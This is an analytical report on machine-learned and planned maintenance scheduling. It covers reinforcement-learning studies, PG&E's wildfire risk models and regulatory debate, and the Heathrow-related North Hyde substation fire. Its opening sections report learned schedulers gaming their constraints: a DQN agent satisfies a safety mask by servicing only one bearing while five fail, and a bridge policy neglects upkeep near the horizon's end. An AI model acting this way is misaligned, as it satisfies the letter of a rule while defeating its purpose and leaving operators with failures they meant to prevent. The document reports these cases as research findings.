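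The second method, action masking, required the scheduler to service a bearing whenever any working bearing had less than 25% of its life left, but the scheduler could choose which bearing to service. PPO with the mask had no failures at a penalty of 5,000 but averaged 1.1 at 10,000. With DQN, about five bearings still failed at most penalties, and costs rose sharply.

DQN's costs suggest how it got round the rule. At a penalty of 100, the masked version cost 33,703. That is exactly the cost of servicing only the longest-lived bearing whenever the mask demanded a service:

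| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Other five bearings, run to failure | 4,731 |
| Longest-lived bearing, running throughout | 8,000 |
| 853 services at a net cost of 24 | 20,472 |
| Five failure penalties | 500 |
| Total | 33,703 |

The mask would force 850 services while the other five bearings passed through their last quarter of life, and the longest-lived bearing would later need three services itself. The paper doesn't list which bearings DQN serviced, but an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The crew would have done about 17 times as many services as under the planner, and five of the six bearings would still have failed. A rule requiring the crew to service the bearing closest to failure would have closed this loophole.

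### What the bearing study can support

The comparison was never meant to show that planning is better than learning in general. The planner had no failures because its designers prohibited them, and Lee and colleagues say that a fair test of the algorithms would give both the same objective. They also list several other limits:

- the study used six bearings from a single dataset;
- all methods received accurate remaining-life figures, which real operators don't have;
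- there were only three training runs per setting, with no tests of statistical significance;
- the researchers didn't try learning methods that build in limits on failures or give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

The failures were also not rare, since every neglected bearing was certain to fail. The study therefore tests whether a scheduler allows delayed damage, but not whether it can learn about failures that almost never occur.

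The planner took about 90 minutes to compute each simulation, while the trained schedulers took about ten seconds, after 40 to 68 minutes of training. A simple rule might do almost as well as either, which would weaken the practical argument for learning. The study tested a rule that serviced bearings when they became critical, and it prevented every failure at a cost of 231,336. That cost implies 7,639 services in 8,000 steps, so the rule as coded probably differed from the rule as described. Servicing each bearing once as it entered the last quarter of its life would take about 65 services and cost about 49,600, less than 1% more than the planner.

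Learned schedulers do better in some other comparisons. *Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Dynamic Inspection* (Estrada-Garcia and Shen, 2026) compares a learned policy with an optimiser that has the same objective, on problems based on the road and storm-sewer networks of Sioux Falls. On larger problems, the learned policy often produced cheaper schedules when computing time was short, and the optimiser produced cheaper ones when it had longer. The basic model requires crews to complete every job by the end of the planning period, even if the component has already failed, so neither method could defer a job indefinitely.

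*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tested learning methods with explicit limits on a combined production and maintenance problem. Violations of the maintenance-failure limit stayed low for all the methods, though they were highest for two that enforce limits through an adjustable penalty. The Hitachi result therefore does not generalize to every learned scheduler.

### Failures beyond the end of the plan

A scheduler can also neglect work because its simulation ends before the consequences arrive. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used PPO to train a policy to maintain three simulated bridges for 20 years, with a shared budget that renewed every four years. The reward favoured keeping all the bridges standing at low cost. Gross calculated the exact probability of failure by following every state the policy could reach. This method is more reliable for rare outcomes than sampling a few thousand runs.

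Under the learned policy, the chance that a bridge would fail within the 20 years was 3.55%, although a policy with no failures was possible. Lack of money did not cause the failures, because the chance of ever using up the budget was about one in a million. When Gross altered the policy's input so that the year was always one of the last four, the chance of failure rose to 7.5%. The policy had apparently learned to do less maintenance near the end because a collapse after the 20 years would not be counted.

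An operator can reduce this effect by simulating well beyond the period of interest, or by penalizing poor asset condition at the end of the simulation. We don't know how large the effect is in practice, because Gross used invented deterioration rates and a single training run.

### The U.S. Virgin Islands water network

Methods that calculate a policy exactly can handle rare situations differently from methods that train one by trial and error. In *Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance*, Seo, Eisenberg and Huang (2026) used linear programming to calculate the best policy for a model of four critical pipes in the network that supplies St. Thomas and St. John. The utility has no sensors on its buried pipes, so the policy had to base repair decisions on tank levels.

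For the undersea pipe between the islands, the best policy had an expected cost of about $1 million, compared with $10 million for always repairing and $32 million for never repairing. When the researchers lowered the daily failure probability from 5% to 0.01% and made repairs more expensive, the policy still chose repair in some states. Changing the discount factor altered the total cost but not the pattern of repairs.

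The contrast with DQN is probably due in part to the method of calculation. The linear programme gives every possible state equal weight as a starting state, however rarely the network reaches it. A learned scheduler trains mostly on common states and may never learn what to do in an unusual one.

The result is weaker evidence about preventing rare failures. A daily failure probability of 0.0001 is about 3.6% a year, far more frequent than a 1 in 1,000 vessel failure. At the original settings, the policy repaired the undersea pipe only in states where a tank on St. John was already below its operating level. Seo and colleagues describe the repairs that remain at low failure probabilities as preventive, but at least some may be responses to a pipe that has already failed. The costs are also illustrative. The model sets a repair and a period of lost service at $10,000 each.

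### Learning about events that almost never happen

Reinforcement learning handles rare events badly. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, showed that estimates of a policy's long-run value vary widely and settle slowly when a rare event strongly affects them. Their solution is to make the event more common in a simulator and then correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling.

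Suppose a failure has a true chance of 1 in 1,000 per step, and the simulator raises it to 1 in 10. Each step with a failure gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01, and each step without one gets 0.999 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11. The scheduler encounters 100 times as many failures, but the weighted average remains correct.

The researchers tested this on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once every four years. Their method raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days, and its estimates settled quickly, while the standard method's fluctuated widely. *FIRE* (2022) later applied the same idea to server failures in edge computing, with a scheduler that learns its own policy.

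For maintenance, the technique has two important limits. It needs the true probability of the event, so if an operator's estimate for a vessel is 33 times too low, the corrected result will reproduce that error. Frank and colleagues also assume that the scheduler's actions don't affect how often the event happens, whereas maintenance is meant to change that. To adapt the method, an operator would need a reliable model of how each repair changes the risk.

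Another approach estimates the chance of a failure from the stages that lead up to it. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that a method that updates its estimate at every step can need far less data than one that counts completed outcomes. If a crack has to pass through three stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of leading to the next, only 1 in 1,000 new cracks ends in failure. But data on each stage is much easier to collect, and multiplying the three chances gives the same 1 in 1,000. This works only if inspectors can observe the stages.

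A scheduler must learn to act on a risk as well as estimate it. Ecoffet and André (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, found that methods which improve a policy in small steps, such as PPO, struggle when important events are rare, because most of their experience doesn't show what to change. In their test, rarity did not affect a method that tried whole policies and kept the best. Their task was choosing a partner to cooperate with, and the rare event was a reward. A rare disaster may be harder, since a policy that ignores it will look good in most trials.

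Further training can remove a model's correct responses to rare cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a medical model first trained on examples that included too few emergencies. For each of 14 high-risk test cases, the model produced at least one expert-level response in twelve attempts, although its typical response was poor. Reinforcement learning improved the average score on these cases, but the number with any expert-level response fell from 14 to five. When the first stage of training included no emergencies, the model never chose emergency treatment.

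Even a scheduler trained to minimise its worst losses has little data to work with, because the worst 0.1% of outcomes in 10,000 simulated years is only ten outcomes. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) fitted a curve to a larger group of bad outcomes and extended it to estimate the most extreme ones. In a financial test, their policies lost less in extreme scenarios than policies trained only on the worst observed cases. Extending the curve is reasonable for market losses, where a crash is a larger version of an ordinary fall, but it would be harder to justify in a plant where ordinary losses come from leaking seals and the extreme one from a ruptured vessel.

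## Deployed rankings: California's power lines

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies electricity to much of northern and central California, and its lines have started some of the state's worst wildfires, including the 2018 Camp Fire. PG&E is the best-documented example of a company that uses machine-learned risk rankings to direct maintenance, because outside reviewers, regulators and an independent safety monitor have published accounts of its work. Those accounts explain well how the ranking works and how many fires the company's equipment starts, but they give much weaker evidence on whether the ranking changed which jobs crews did.

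### How the model ranks a line

PG&E's *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024) describes the planning model for overhead distribution lines, which carry power from substations to customers. It estimates risk for a whole fire season, from 1 June to 30 November:

risk = chance of an outage × chance that the outage starts a fire × consequence of the fire

The calculation has five steps:

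1. **Outages.** Twenty-three models each predict one kind of event. Fourteen cover equipment failures, such as a fallen conductor or a leaking transformer. The other nine cover contact with trees, animals, vehicles and other objects, and score squares of land 100 metres on a side.
2. **Ignitions.** A further model estimates the chance that each kind of outage starts a fire.
3. **Consequences.** Another model estimates the acres burned, buildings damaged and deaths if a fire starts at that place. It draws on past fires, weather, terrain, evacuation, firefighting and simulated fires from the software company Technosylva. A formula turns the three outcomes into one score.
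4. **Adding up.** PG&E sums the risk from all these events along each circuit segment, a stretch of line short enough to plan as one project.
5. **Ranking.** It divides the total by the segment's miles of overhead conductor and sorts the results.

Suppose a four-mile segment averages 0.5 outages a season and one outage in 50 starts a fire. That gives 0.01 ignitions a season. If a fire there scores 3,000 on the consequence scale, the segment's risk is 30, so it ranks at 7.5 per mile.

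This design gives a common harmless outage and a rare dangerous one separate probabilities, which avoids the single-label problem in the earlier example of seals and vessels. Dividing by miles roughly ranks segments by risk removed per unit of cost, since longer segments cost more to rebuild. But it can also rank a short dangerous stretch too low. A ten-mile segment with a risk of 40 concentrated in one mile scores 4 per mile, below a segment with an even risk of 5 per mile.

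Planners use the results to choose where to install stronger equipment, bury lines, cut trees and replace poles. They also use the ranking to help decide which equipment to inspect next year and which repairs to do first. They combine it with expert judgement, budgets, crew capacity and regulatory commitments, so a low score doesn't automatically postpone a job.

Some equipment gets no score because its data are missing or don't match across databases. PG&E says this affects a small number of assets, but the documentation doesn't explain where they go in the ranking.

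### How the versions differ

PG&E has replaced the model several times since 2019. The energy consultancy E3 reviewed version 2 for the company in *E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model* (Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues, 2021), and has also reviewed later versions.

| Version | Chance of ignition | Consequence of a fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Regression on weather, vegetation and equipment | One simulated score for each circuit |
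| 2 (2021) | Two models trained directly on ignitions | Eight-hour fire simulations on a fine grid |
| 3 (2023 plan) | 17 models of separate causes | Past fires, satellite data, and simulated flame length and speed |
| 4 (approved January 2024) | 23 models of separate causes | 24-hour simulations, with adjustments for evacuation and firefighting |

PG&E had very few ignitions on which to train Version 2. It started with about 850 that involved conductors and 470 caused by vegetation. After it removed those outside the fire season or the official high-threat districts, 240 conductor ignitions and 220 vegetation ignitions remained. PG&E used maximum entropy, a method that identifies conditions more common at ignition sites than elsewhere, with as few other assumptions as possible. The method has fewer than 100 parameters, so it suits small datasets.

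Training on outages would have provided far more data, but outages, like fallen wires, are a flawed substitute for ignitions because many happen in winter storms. In a comparison that Orans and colleagues requested, a model trained on vegetation ignitions predicted them with an AUC of 0.684, against 0.658 for a model trained on outages. The outage model also assigned too much risk to the wet coast. Version 4 predicts outages first, then the chance that an outage causes an ignition. This approach uses the larger dataset while correcting for where outages start fires. It also links the score more closely to repairs, because replacing a rotten pole prevents pole failures.

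The ranking changed substantially between versions 3 and 4. Under version 3, the riskiest 10,000 miles of line in the high-threat districts carried 80% of the risk, while under version 4, the riskiest 14,500 miles or so carry that share. Relative risk fell in the western Sierra Nevada and rose in the coastal mountains, mostly because of changes to the consequence model. A segment's rank therefore depends partly on which version PG&E uses.

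PG&E maintains that work plans based on an earlier version don't become outdated or incorrect. This is reasonable for jobs near the top of both lists. But for a segment that ranked low in version 3 and high in version 4, the earlier deferral may have been based on a wrong estimate. E3's reviewers recommended including uncertainty in version 4's results to make them more stable.

According to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), PG&E plans to update the consequence model again, adding fires that spread from building to building. It expects to approve the next version by the end of June 2027.

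### What E3 found in 2021

On the 2019 fire season, which none of the models had been trained on, version 1 predicted where ignitions would happen no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. Version 2 scored 0.74 for ignitions involving conductors and 0.64 for those caused by vegetation. In 2021, crews were still doing work planned with version 1, although expert judgement and separate consequence scores also shaped those plans.

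Orans and colleagues concluded that version 2 was suitable for its narrow purpose of showing where PG&E should concentrate long-term work. They warned that two models with the same AUC can differ in how many ignitions occur on the few per cent of lines they rank riskiest, which may be all that crews can treat.

The reviewers also asked for a list showing how the new model had changed the choice of work. PG&E couldn't provide one because it kept no before-and-after record. The reviewers found that the model's results matched the judgment of the company's experts but didn't yet add much to what the experts knew. It is therefore difficult to credit the model with preventing fires or blame it for deferring work, since the experts might have made the same choices without it.

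Consequence scores varied by a factor of about 10,000 between places and had the largest effect on the ranking. For each location, the software simulated a fire on each of the 452 worst historical weather days. PG&E scored catastrophic fires at about 13,000, destructive ones at about 7,000 and all others at close to zero, then averaged the scores for each location.

Under this scheme, a place where two simulated fires in 100 are destructive scores 140, while a place where one in 100 is catastrophic scores 130. If the chance of ignition is the same, the first place ranks higher. That order is right only if a catastrophic fire is less than twice as bad as a destructive one. If it is ten times as bad, the ranking has the wrong objective, even if every probability is correct.

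Orans and colleagues recommended a continuous scale instead of sharp categories. They also wanted PG&E to keep the spread of the 452 results, because a place with many moderate fires can have the same average as one with a few terrible ones.

### Why a few fires carry most of the loss

Most fires that start at power lines stay small. The size table in Filsinger Energy Partners' report lists 1,959 ignitions from PG&E equipment in high-threat districts between 2014 and 2025. Only 17, about one in 115, grew beyond 5,000 acres, and ten of those happened in 2017.

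Researchers often describe fire sizes with a power law, in which the share of fires larger than size x is proportional to x^(−α). Mitchell (2023), in *Tail Risk and Event Statistics for Utility Planning*, puts α at about 0.44 for California's power-line fires between 2005 and 2019. If α is rounded to 0.5, quadrupling x halves the share of fires larger than x.

When α is below 1, the average doesn't settle down as data accumulate, because sooner or later a new fire is large enough to pull it up. Without a limit on fire size, the theoretical average is infinite. Real fires run out of land to burn, so analysts cut the distribution off at some maximum. With α = 0.5, the average takes a simple form:

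average size = √(smallest size × largest size)

If the smallest fire counted is 100 acres, the choice of cut-off has a large effect:

| Largest possible fire | Average fire |
|---|---|
| 25,000 acres | 1,600 acres |
| 50,000 acres | 2,200 acres |
| 500,000 acres | 7,100 acres |
| 1,000,000 acres | 10,000 acres |

With a cut-off of 500,000 acres, about 3% of these fires exceed 50,000 acres, but that 3% accounts for 69% of the land burned. A company with 20 of these fires on record would have about a 53% chance of having had none above 50,000 acres. In that case, its historical average would miss most of the expected damage.

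The choice of curve matters as much as the cut-off. Mitchell compared a power law, capped at $40 billion, with the gamma distribution that San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) had used for wildfire losses. The capped power law gave a 14% chance of a loss above $10.5 billion, while the gamma distribution gave 0.03%. SDG&E later switched to a power law, which raised its estimate of total wildfire risk by 15%.

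No one knows the right cut-off. PG&E tested cut-offs between 1.5 and 100 times the Camp Fire's losses and chose five times. Mitchell calls the method rigorous but points out that it still extends a curve into a range with no data. For burned area, PG&E and SDG&E used a maximum of 500,000 acres, although the 2021 Dixie Fire had already burned more than 960,000.

Raising the cut-off doesn't change the order of the lines if it multiplies every line's consequence by the same factor, but it can if some lines can start much larger fires than others. This is why the length of the simulations became controversial.

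### Eight-hour fires

Version 2 stopped each simulated fire after eight hours. Technosylva told PG&E that eight hours was a typical first burning period, that weather forecasts were most accurate over that time, and that a fixed length made scores comparable across the territory. The company also said its simulations matched real fires well over those eight hours. The simulations left out firefighting, which has more influence the longer a fire burns.

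Mitchell objects that the eight-hour limit on simulations works as a hidden cut-off. In PG&E's simulation data, fire sizes fell off sharply at about 25,000 acres, although real fires in the worst conditions sometimes exceed 200,000. The limit also affects the ranking. If a fire would take 12 hours to reach a town, the simulation records no damage there, so the line where it started looks harmless. In version 2, lines near towns tended to score higher than remote ones.

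San Diego County's three largest fires on record, in 1970, 2003 and 2007, each burned at least 170,000 acres and together caused more loss than all the county's other fires combined. SDG&E's model, which also simulated only the first eight hours of each fire, gave its highest consequence scores to places in and just east of the towns. It gave lower scores to the more remote mountains further east, although large fires can start there and spread west. Three fires are a small sample for testing the model, but they caused most of the damage it is supposed to predict.

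Southern California Edison (SCE) argued that the limit made little difference. At a workshop in July 2023, it presented maps of simulated losses after eight and 24 hours and said that the same areas stood out on both, although losses were higher after 24 hours. Mitchell replied that an eight-hour ranking would miss the few places where the maps differ. If one of SCE's example ignitions were slightly further from a neighbourhood, the fire would reach houses within 24 hours but not within eight.

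PG&E had already reduced its dependence on simulated fire size in version 3, and version 4 uses 24-hour simulations. Both changes should help remote lines that threaten distant towns. But longer simulations are less reliable, so they may replace a consistent error with a more random one.

### Wind as a common cause

Power lines start less than 10% of California's wildfires but a large share of the worst ones. As of November 2022, eight of the 20 most destructive fires in the state's records were electrical, and those eight caused 66% of the group's losses.

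Mitchell attributes this to wind, which damages equipment, helps sparks ignite vegetation, makes fires harder to control and spreads them faster. In SDG&E's data, the outage rate rose about tenfold for every 15 to 20 mph increase in gust speed. Reliability engineers call a condition like wind a common cause, because it makes several things go wrong together.

A common cause creates a problem for any model that multiplies a seasonal chance of ignition by an average consequence. Suppose a line has the following fire season:

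| | Calm days | Windy days |
|---|---|---|
| Number of days | 173 | 10 |
| Chance of ignition per day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average loss if a fire starts | $1 million | $1 billion |

Adding up the expected loss day by day gives about $10 million for the season, nearly all of it from the windy days. A model that averages first would multiply a seasonal ignition chance of 1.17% by an average loss of $55.6 million to get $650,000. Both averages are correct, but the result is about 15 times too low because it ignores that ignitions are more likely on the days when they would do more damage. The error would be much smaller for a line in a sheltered valley, so the model could rank the windy line below it.

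PG&E's versions have handled this differently. Version 2 simulated fires only on the worst weather days, which kept the severe consequences but treated every ignition as if it happened on one of those days, and PG&E then scaled the total down. Its variable selection also dropped several wind measures from the conductor model. Orans and colleagues thought that related variables, such as tree height, might carry the same information, and that hourly wind would be more useful than an annual average.

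Version 3 estimated the chance of a destructive fire from the share of all days with dangerous conditions, according to E3's review, which Mitchell quotes. This looks like the averaging in the example. Version 4 adds dry, windy conditions to the consequence model but still multiplies a seasonal ignition chance by an expected consequence, so some of the error may remain.

### What the Commission decided

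Joseph Mitchell wrote the paper for the Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a group that takes part in cases before the California Public Utilities Commission. The Commission's safety staff requested it, and the draft is dated July 2023. The paper recommends that all utility risk models either use a power law or show that their results are consistent with one.

The argument had started in 2021, when Commission staff proposed power laws as a best practice and then withdrew the label after utilities and other parties commented. The Commission put off the question in Decision 21-11-009 but required any best practice for wildfire modelling to "sufficiently incorporate high-end losses".

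The utilities had given their main answers before the 2023 draft. PG&E reported in September 2021 that it had data on too few catastrophic fires to prove that a power law was better than its existing curve, which fitted small and moderate losses slightly better. It still adopted the power law for its company-wide risk estimate because the old curve gave too little weight to extreme losses, but it declined to recommend the method for general use. SCE argued in 2022 that power laws are helpful where detailed data are missing but should not replace analysis of individual segments. It preferred to use the worst eight-hour result for each segment.

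SCE then began to select some lines for burial based only on how severe a fire would be, without estimating its probability. This prevents a probability close to zero from lowering the priority of a line whose failure would be severe. Mitchell objects that a company with a financial interest shouldn't decide which risks are acceptable, and that customers, including the poorest, pay for the extra work.

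According to the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), the Commission's current rules require utilities to use expected (average) values in their cost-benefit calculations and allow them to add an analysis of tail values. A utility that ranks its lines by average consequence is therefore following the rules, even where a severe fire adds little to the average because the model underestimates its probability.

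### The Advisory Board's proposed test

The Board's seven members advise California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety. The Office asked for advice after the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles in January 2025, which killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. The Board's final staff draft, dated May 2026, examines how the models estimate consequences but not how they estimate ignitions.

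All three large utilities use weather from past days in their planning models; PG&E uses 571 days. This guarantees realistic combinations of wind, heat and dryness, but it leaves out extremes that haven't happened yet. The equations behind the usual simulations come from laboratory fires with winds below 12 mph, equivalent to about 30 mph outdoors. Gusts in Los Angeles reached 70 to 80 mph, and 100 mph in places, and carried embers far ahead of the flames.

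The Board's most useful recommendation for ranking is that the Office should require utilities to compare the order of their circuits under expected values with the order under maximum or tail values. Suppose two segments have the same chance of starting a fire:

| | Segment near a town | Remote segment upwind of a city |
|---|---|---|
| Fires that cause damage | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| Loss when damage occurs | $200 million | $1.5 billion |
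| Expected loss per fire | $40 million | $30 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of fires | $200 million | $1.5 billion |

The segment near the town ranks first on expected loss, and the remote one ranks first on tail loss. Neither order is automatically right, but planners can use large differences between them to find low-ranked segments that deserve a closer look. If the two orders are nearly the same, the dispute about averages matters much less for choosing work.

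The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board doesn't know which result to expect. SDG&E told it that adding more extreme scenarios would barely change expected values. That may be true, but a scenario that hardly moves the average can still completely change a ranking by tail loss. PG&E's documentation for version 4 contains no such comparison.

The Board also advises the Office to be cautious about basing decisions on absolute risk values, to carry out the Board's 2025 recommendations on risk models, and to make utilities test alternatives to fire simulations. Some utilities report risk to up to 15 decimal places, although PG&E reported a "poor correlation" between simulated and actual numbers of destroyed buildings.

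Technosylva sent the only public comment on an earlier draft. The company said its models capture wind-driven fires particularly well and cited a study of past fires. The Board's staff answered that the study counted anything above 18.6 mph as high wind, and made no substantive changes to the draft. SCE seems to have moved closer to the Board's position. It now accepts that historical fires may not show the full range of extreme events and is developing a model that adds a range of possible outcomes to its simulations.

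### Low-ranked repairs

When inspectors find a defect on a PG&E line, they create a repair tag and assign its priority using a guide with photographs and examples. Priority A is the most urgent, followed by X, B, E and F. PG&E then uses modelled risk to help order the work, so a repair can wait because of its priority, its modelled risk or both.

PG&E opens new tags quickly; its 2025 inspections produced about 91,000 priority E findings, according to figures in Filsinger Energy Partners' 2026 report. The company has promised regulators that it will reduce the risk from open tags in high-threat areas every year. It makes the most progress toward such a target by closing the tags with the highest modelled risk, and closing a tag with a low estimated risk contributes little, however long the tag has been open.

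PG&E has started to group repairs instead of taking each tag separately. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which PG&E closed about 8,200 tags by working through whole circuits. In 2025, PG&E grouped tags by distance and by circuit protection zone, the section of line that a protective device can isolate. The finished plans covered 16,891 tags on 21 circuits, at a cost of about $200 million. PG&E provisionally planned to include 50,000 tags in 2026.

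Grouping reduces quiet deferral within the chosen zones. Once crews have switched off a section and brought in their equipment, a minor repair there costs little extra, so they can do it even though it would never have reached the top of the list. PG&E reported that the pilot cut the cost of replacing poles and overhead equipment by nearly 20%. But grouping doesn't help low-ranked tags in zones that PG&E hasn't chosen, and these may wait longer while crews work elsewhere.

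For the 2026 report, the safety monitor's staff also checked what happens to tags that wait. They looked at 400 structures with open E tags and deliberately included many old tags. They referred 19 to PG&E for another look, and the company raised the priority of five, four of them to X. All five dated from 2019 to 2021. Of the tags they checked, staff referred 13% of those from 2019 and 14% of those from 2021, but none from 2024 or 2025.

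Most of the low-priority tags therefore still seemed to be in the right class, which supports PG&E's decision to leave them. A few had become urgent while they waited, and PG&E's own process had not raised them. The sample overrepresented old tags, so it can't show how many urgent defects remain in the whole backlog.

Two of the 39 ignition investigations the monitor reviewed involved equipment with an open tag for the defect that caused the fire. One was an incorrectly installed clamp. PG&E created a priority E tag for it in June 2021, with repair due in June 2022. Staff reassessed the clamp in 2022, 2023 and 2024, recorded no change each time, and left the tag open until the clamp started a fire in 2025. The yearly checks gave little protection because a badly installed clamp can look the same every year until it fails. The delay was on record, so this was not quiet deferral in the strict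 sense.

The other was a fuse low on liquid that failed 12 days after an inspector tagged it. In 2024 PG&E had moved such fuses from priority B to E because its risk committee judged that replacing them was about as risky as waiting. Most of the other 37 fires involved vegetation, equipment without a relevant open tag, or mistakes during work, so clearing the backlog would prevent only some ignitions.

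PG&E also removes jobs by cancelling tags. In 2025 it reviewed 268,702 tags and cancelled 37,309, mostly because reviewers found no condition that justified a repair. The monitor checked 33 cancelled tags from an early set of data (one priority A and 32 priority B) and accepted 30 of the cancellations. It asked for more information about the other three. One tag listed a pole replacement as complete, but the monitor found no photographs or records to confirm it. A false "completed" entry is worse than a low rank because it takes the job off the list and records a repair that never happened.

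Protective relays are largely missing from the risk calculations, so better fire predictions won't move them up the rankings. Relays detect faults and trigger the switches that isolate them, and their own failures can go unnoticed. PG&E has nearly 30,000 relays, and 23% are past their useful life, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' 2025 report. An internal PG&E review found that the company's substation risk models did not adequately account for them.

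### The line that started the Dixie Fire

The Dixie Fire of July 2021, California's largest recorded wildfire from a single ignition, started where a tree touched a PG&E distribution line in a remote canyon. Neither PG&E's model documentation nor the published reviews by E3, Mitchell and the safety monitor establish where the ranking placed that line. If it was near the bottom, the fire would be the clearest known example of a learned model deferring work before a disaster. Confirming the line's rank would require another source, such as PG&E's filings to the federal court that was supervising its criminal probation at the time.

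The line may have ranked low. Work in 2021 still relied partly on version 1, which predicted ignitions no better than chance, and version 2's eight-hour limit tended to lower the scores of remote lines. But neither fact establishes what happened to this line.

A low rank alone wouldn't prove that the model caused the Dixie fire either. Investigators would need to know which version of the model planners used, what work they would have done if the line had ranked higher, and whether that work would have removed the tree in time. Wind played a smaller part than in many power-line disasters, and Mitchell classes the fire as driven mainly by vegetation, so better modelling of extreme wind might not have raised the line's rank.

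### Fewer ignitions since 2021

PG&E's equipment now starts fewer fires, which is the best argument for the company's overall approach. Total ignitions fell from 1,382 in 2021 to 879 in 2025. In the high-threat districts, the monitor's size table shows 208 in 2021 and 86 in 2025, the lowest count in the table, which begins in 2014. Fires started by PG&E's equipment destroyed no buildings in the three years to 2025.

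Weather explains some of the variation between years, so PG&E also tracks the number of ignitions in dangerous conditions per 100,000 miles of line exposed to those conditions for a day. That rate fell from 3.23 in 2017 to 1.06 in the 12 months to September 2025. Most of the decline came before 2022, and the rate has since stayed close to its lowest level.

These figures don't show how much the ranking contributed. PG&E also introduced settings that cut power within a fraction of a second when they detect a fault. Filsinger Energy Partners reports that these reduce ignitions by 65%, though they cause more outages for customers. PG&E also shuts lines down before dangerous winds. Both measures work on lines that crews haven't repaired, so they could produce much of the improvement even if the ranking were poor.

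Pole failures illustrate the difficulty. Outages from failed poles rose from 823 in 2020 to 2,903 in 2025, while ignitions from failed poles fell from 80 in 2018 to six in 2025. This could mean PG&E replaced the poles most likely to start fires and was right to defer the rest. It could also mean poles are deteriorating everywhere and the fast settings are preventing the fires. The monitor is still investigating.

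The same protections worsen the problem of selective labels in the next round of training. If PG&E switches off a line before a storm, the lack of an ignition that day may lead a model to underestimate the line's risk. PG&E corrected version 4's data for the probable effect of the fast settings. That correction is an estimate, and it matters more as the protections prevent more of the ignitions that the model would otherwise learn from.

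The record for severe fires is even harder to interpret. No fire from PG&E's equipment in the high-threat districts exceeded 100 acres in 2025. But between 2014 and 2025, an average of only one ignition in 115 grew beyond 5,000 acres. At that rate, 86 independent ignitions would produce no fire of that size about 47% of the time, or about 71% if the exceptional year of 2017 is excluded from the average. The lower number of ignitions alone could therefore explain a year without a large fire, even if PG&E had become no better at finding the lines where a fire would do the most damage.

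## What accident investigations show about deferred work

PG&E kept no record comparing the work it chose before and after it adopted its new model. Accident investigators, however, can sometimes trace what happened to a single job by reading the work orders, questioning the planners and sending the broken part to a laboratory. The most detailed recent example is the transformer fire at North Hyde substation in west London, which closed Heathrow Airport in March 2025. Four earlier accidents in the United States also show what information operators use to set priorities and what they leave out.

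None of the five accidents involved a learned model, as far as the investigators' reports show. Engineers, fixed formulas and ordinary software set the order of work. The accidents are still relevant because a model trained on the same records would lack the same information.

### The fire at North Hyde

The main source is the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system. The government and Ofgem commissioned NESO to review the incident.

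North Hyde had three large transformers, all owned by National Grid, the company that runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales. Two of them, SGT1 and SGT3, dated from 1968 and stood next to each other. The third, SGT2, dated from 2010, stood about 30 metres away and was on standby.

At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, SGT3 disconnected and caught fire. SGT2 switched in automatically, so nobody lost power at first. But the fire damaged SGT1's wiring and probably one of its connectors, and SGT1 disconnected 28 minutes later. SGT2 shared a circuit with SGT1, so the substation lost all its supplies. The outage cut power to 71,655 customers and to one of Heathrow's three supply points, and the airport decided to close at 01:11. According to City AM's *Heathrow*, the closure affected more than 270,000 passengers, and airlines put their costs at £80 million to £100 million.

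The fire started at one of SGT3's bushings, the insulated connectors that carry current into and out of a transformer. National Grid hired Doble, a transformer specialist, to examine the remains. Doble found signs that moisture had entered the bushing and that electricity had arced inside it. The moisture most likely caused a short circuit, which ignited the transformer's oil. The fire did too much damage for anyone to be more certain, but London Fire Brigade's separate investigation reached a similar conclusion.

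### The warning in 2018

National Grid had evidence of moisture in that bushing almost seven years earlier. In July 2018, staff took oil samples from the bushings during basic maintenance on SGT3. One sample had a "category 1" moisture level, the highest in the company's guidance. According to the guidance, this level indicated "an imminent fault and that the bushing should be replaced". The transformer should have stayed out of service until staff replaced the bushing or took other steps to control the risk. Staff recorded the reading in the company's online system, but nobody took the required action.

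The replacement therefore seems never to have been listed as a job that planners could rank. The effect was the same as if they had quietly deferred it, but a better ranking couldn't have raised its priority.

National Grid had later chances to notice the problem. In December 2020 it issued a clearer procedure for oil sampling but didn't ask staff to check existing records against it. NESO thinks a review of past category 1 readings might have revealed that SGT3 had no protection in place. The review would probably have been a small task, since the reading was already in the system.

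### Four postponed outages

Planners repeatedly postponed SGT3's next basic maintenance, which was a separate job. Crews can do this work only when the transformer is switched off, so each attempt needed an outage.

| Planned date | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2021 | Delayed | National Grid gave priority to "other higher risk works" |
| 10 October 2022 | Cancelled shortly beforehand | A problem on SGT1; National Grid said it couldn't find a new date in the next planning year |
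| 2 September 2024 | Cancelled | A defect at nearby Iver substation meant that North Hyde had to stay in service |
| 19 May 2025 | Moved to 17 November 2025 | To make the best use of National Grid's resources |

Only the 2021 delay clearly came from ranking SGT3 against other work by risk. That choice may have been reasonable given the information planners had, since the maintenance wasn't yet overdue and the other work may have been urgent. But if planners compared the risks without the 2018 reading, they relied on a wrong estimate for SGT3.

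The outages planned for 2022 and 2024 did not go ahead because of faults elsewhere on the network. Ranking the maintenance higher would not have fixed the faults in SGT1 or the equipment at Iver, although planners who knew about the reading might have looked harder for another date. The last postponement made no difference to the fire, because the original date, in May 2025, was two months after it.

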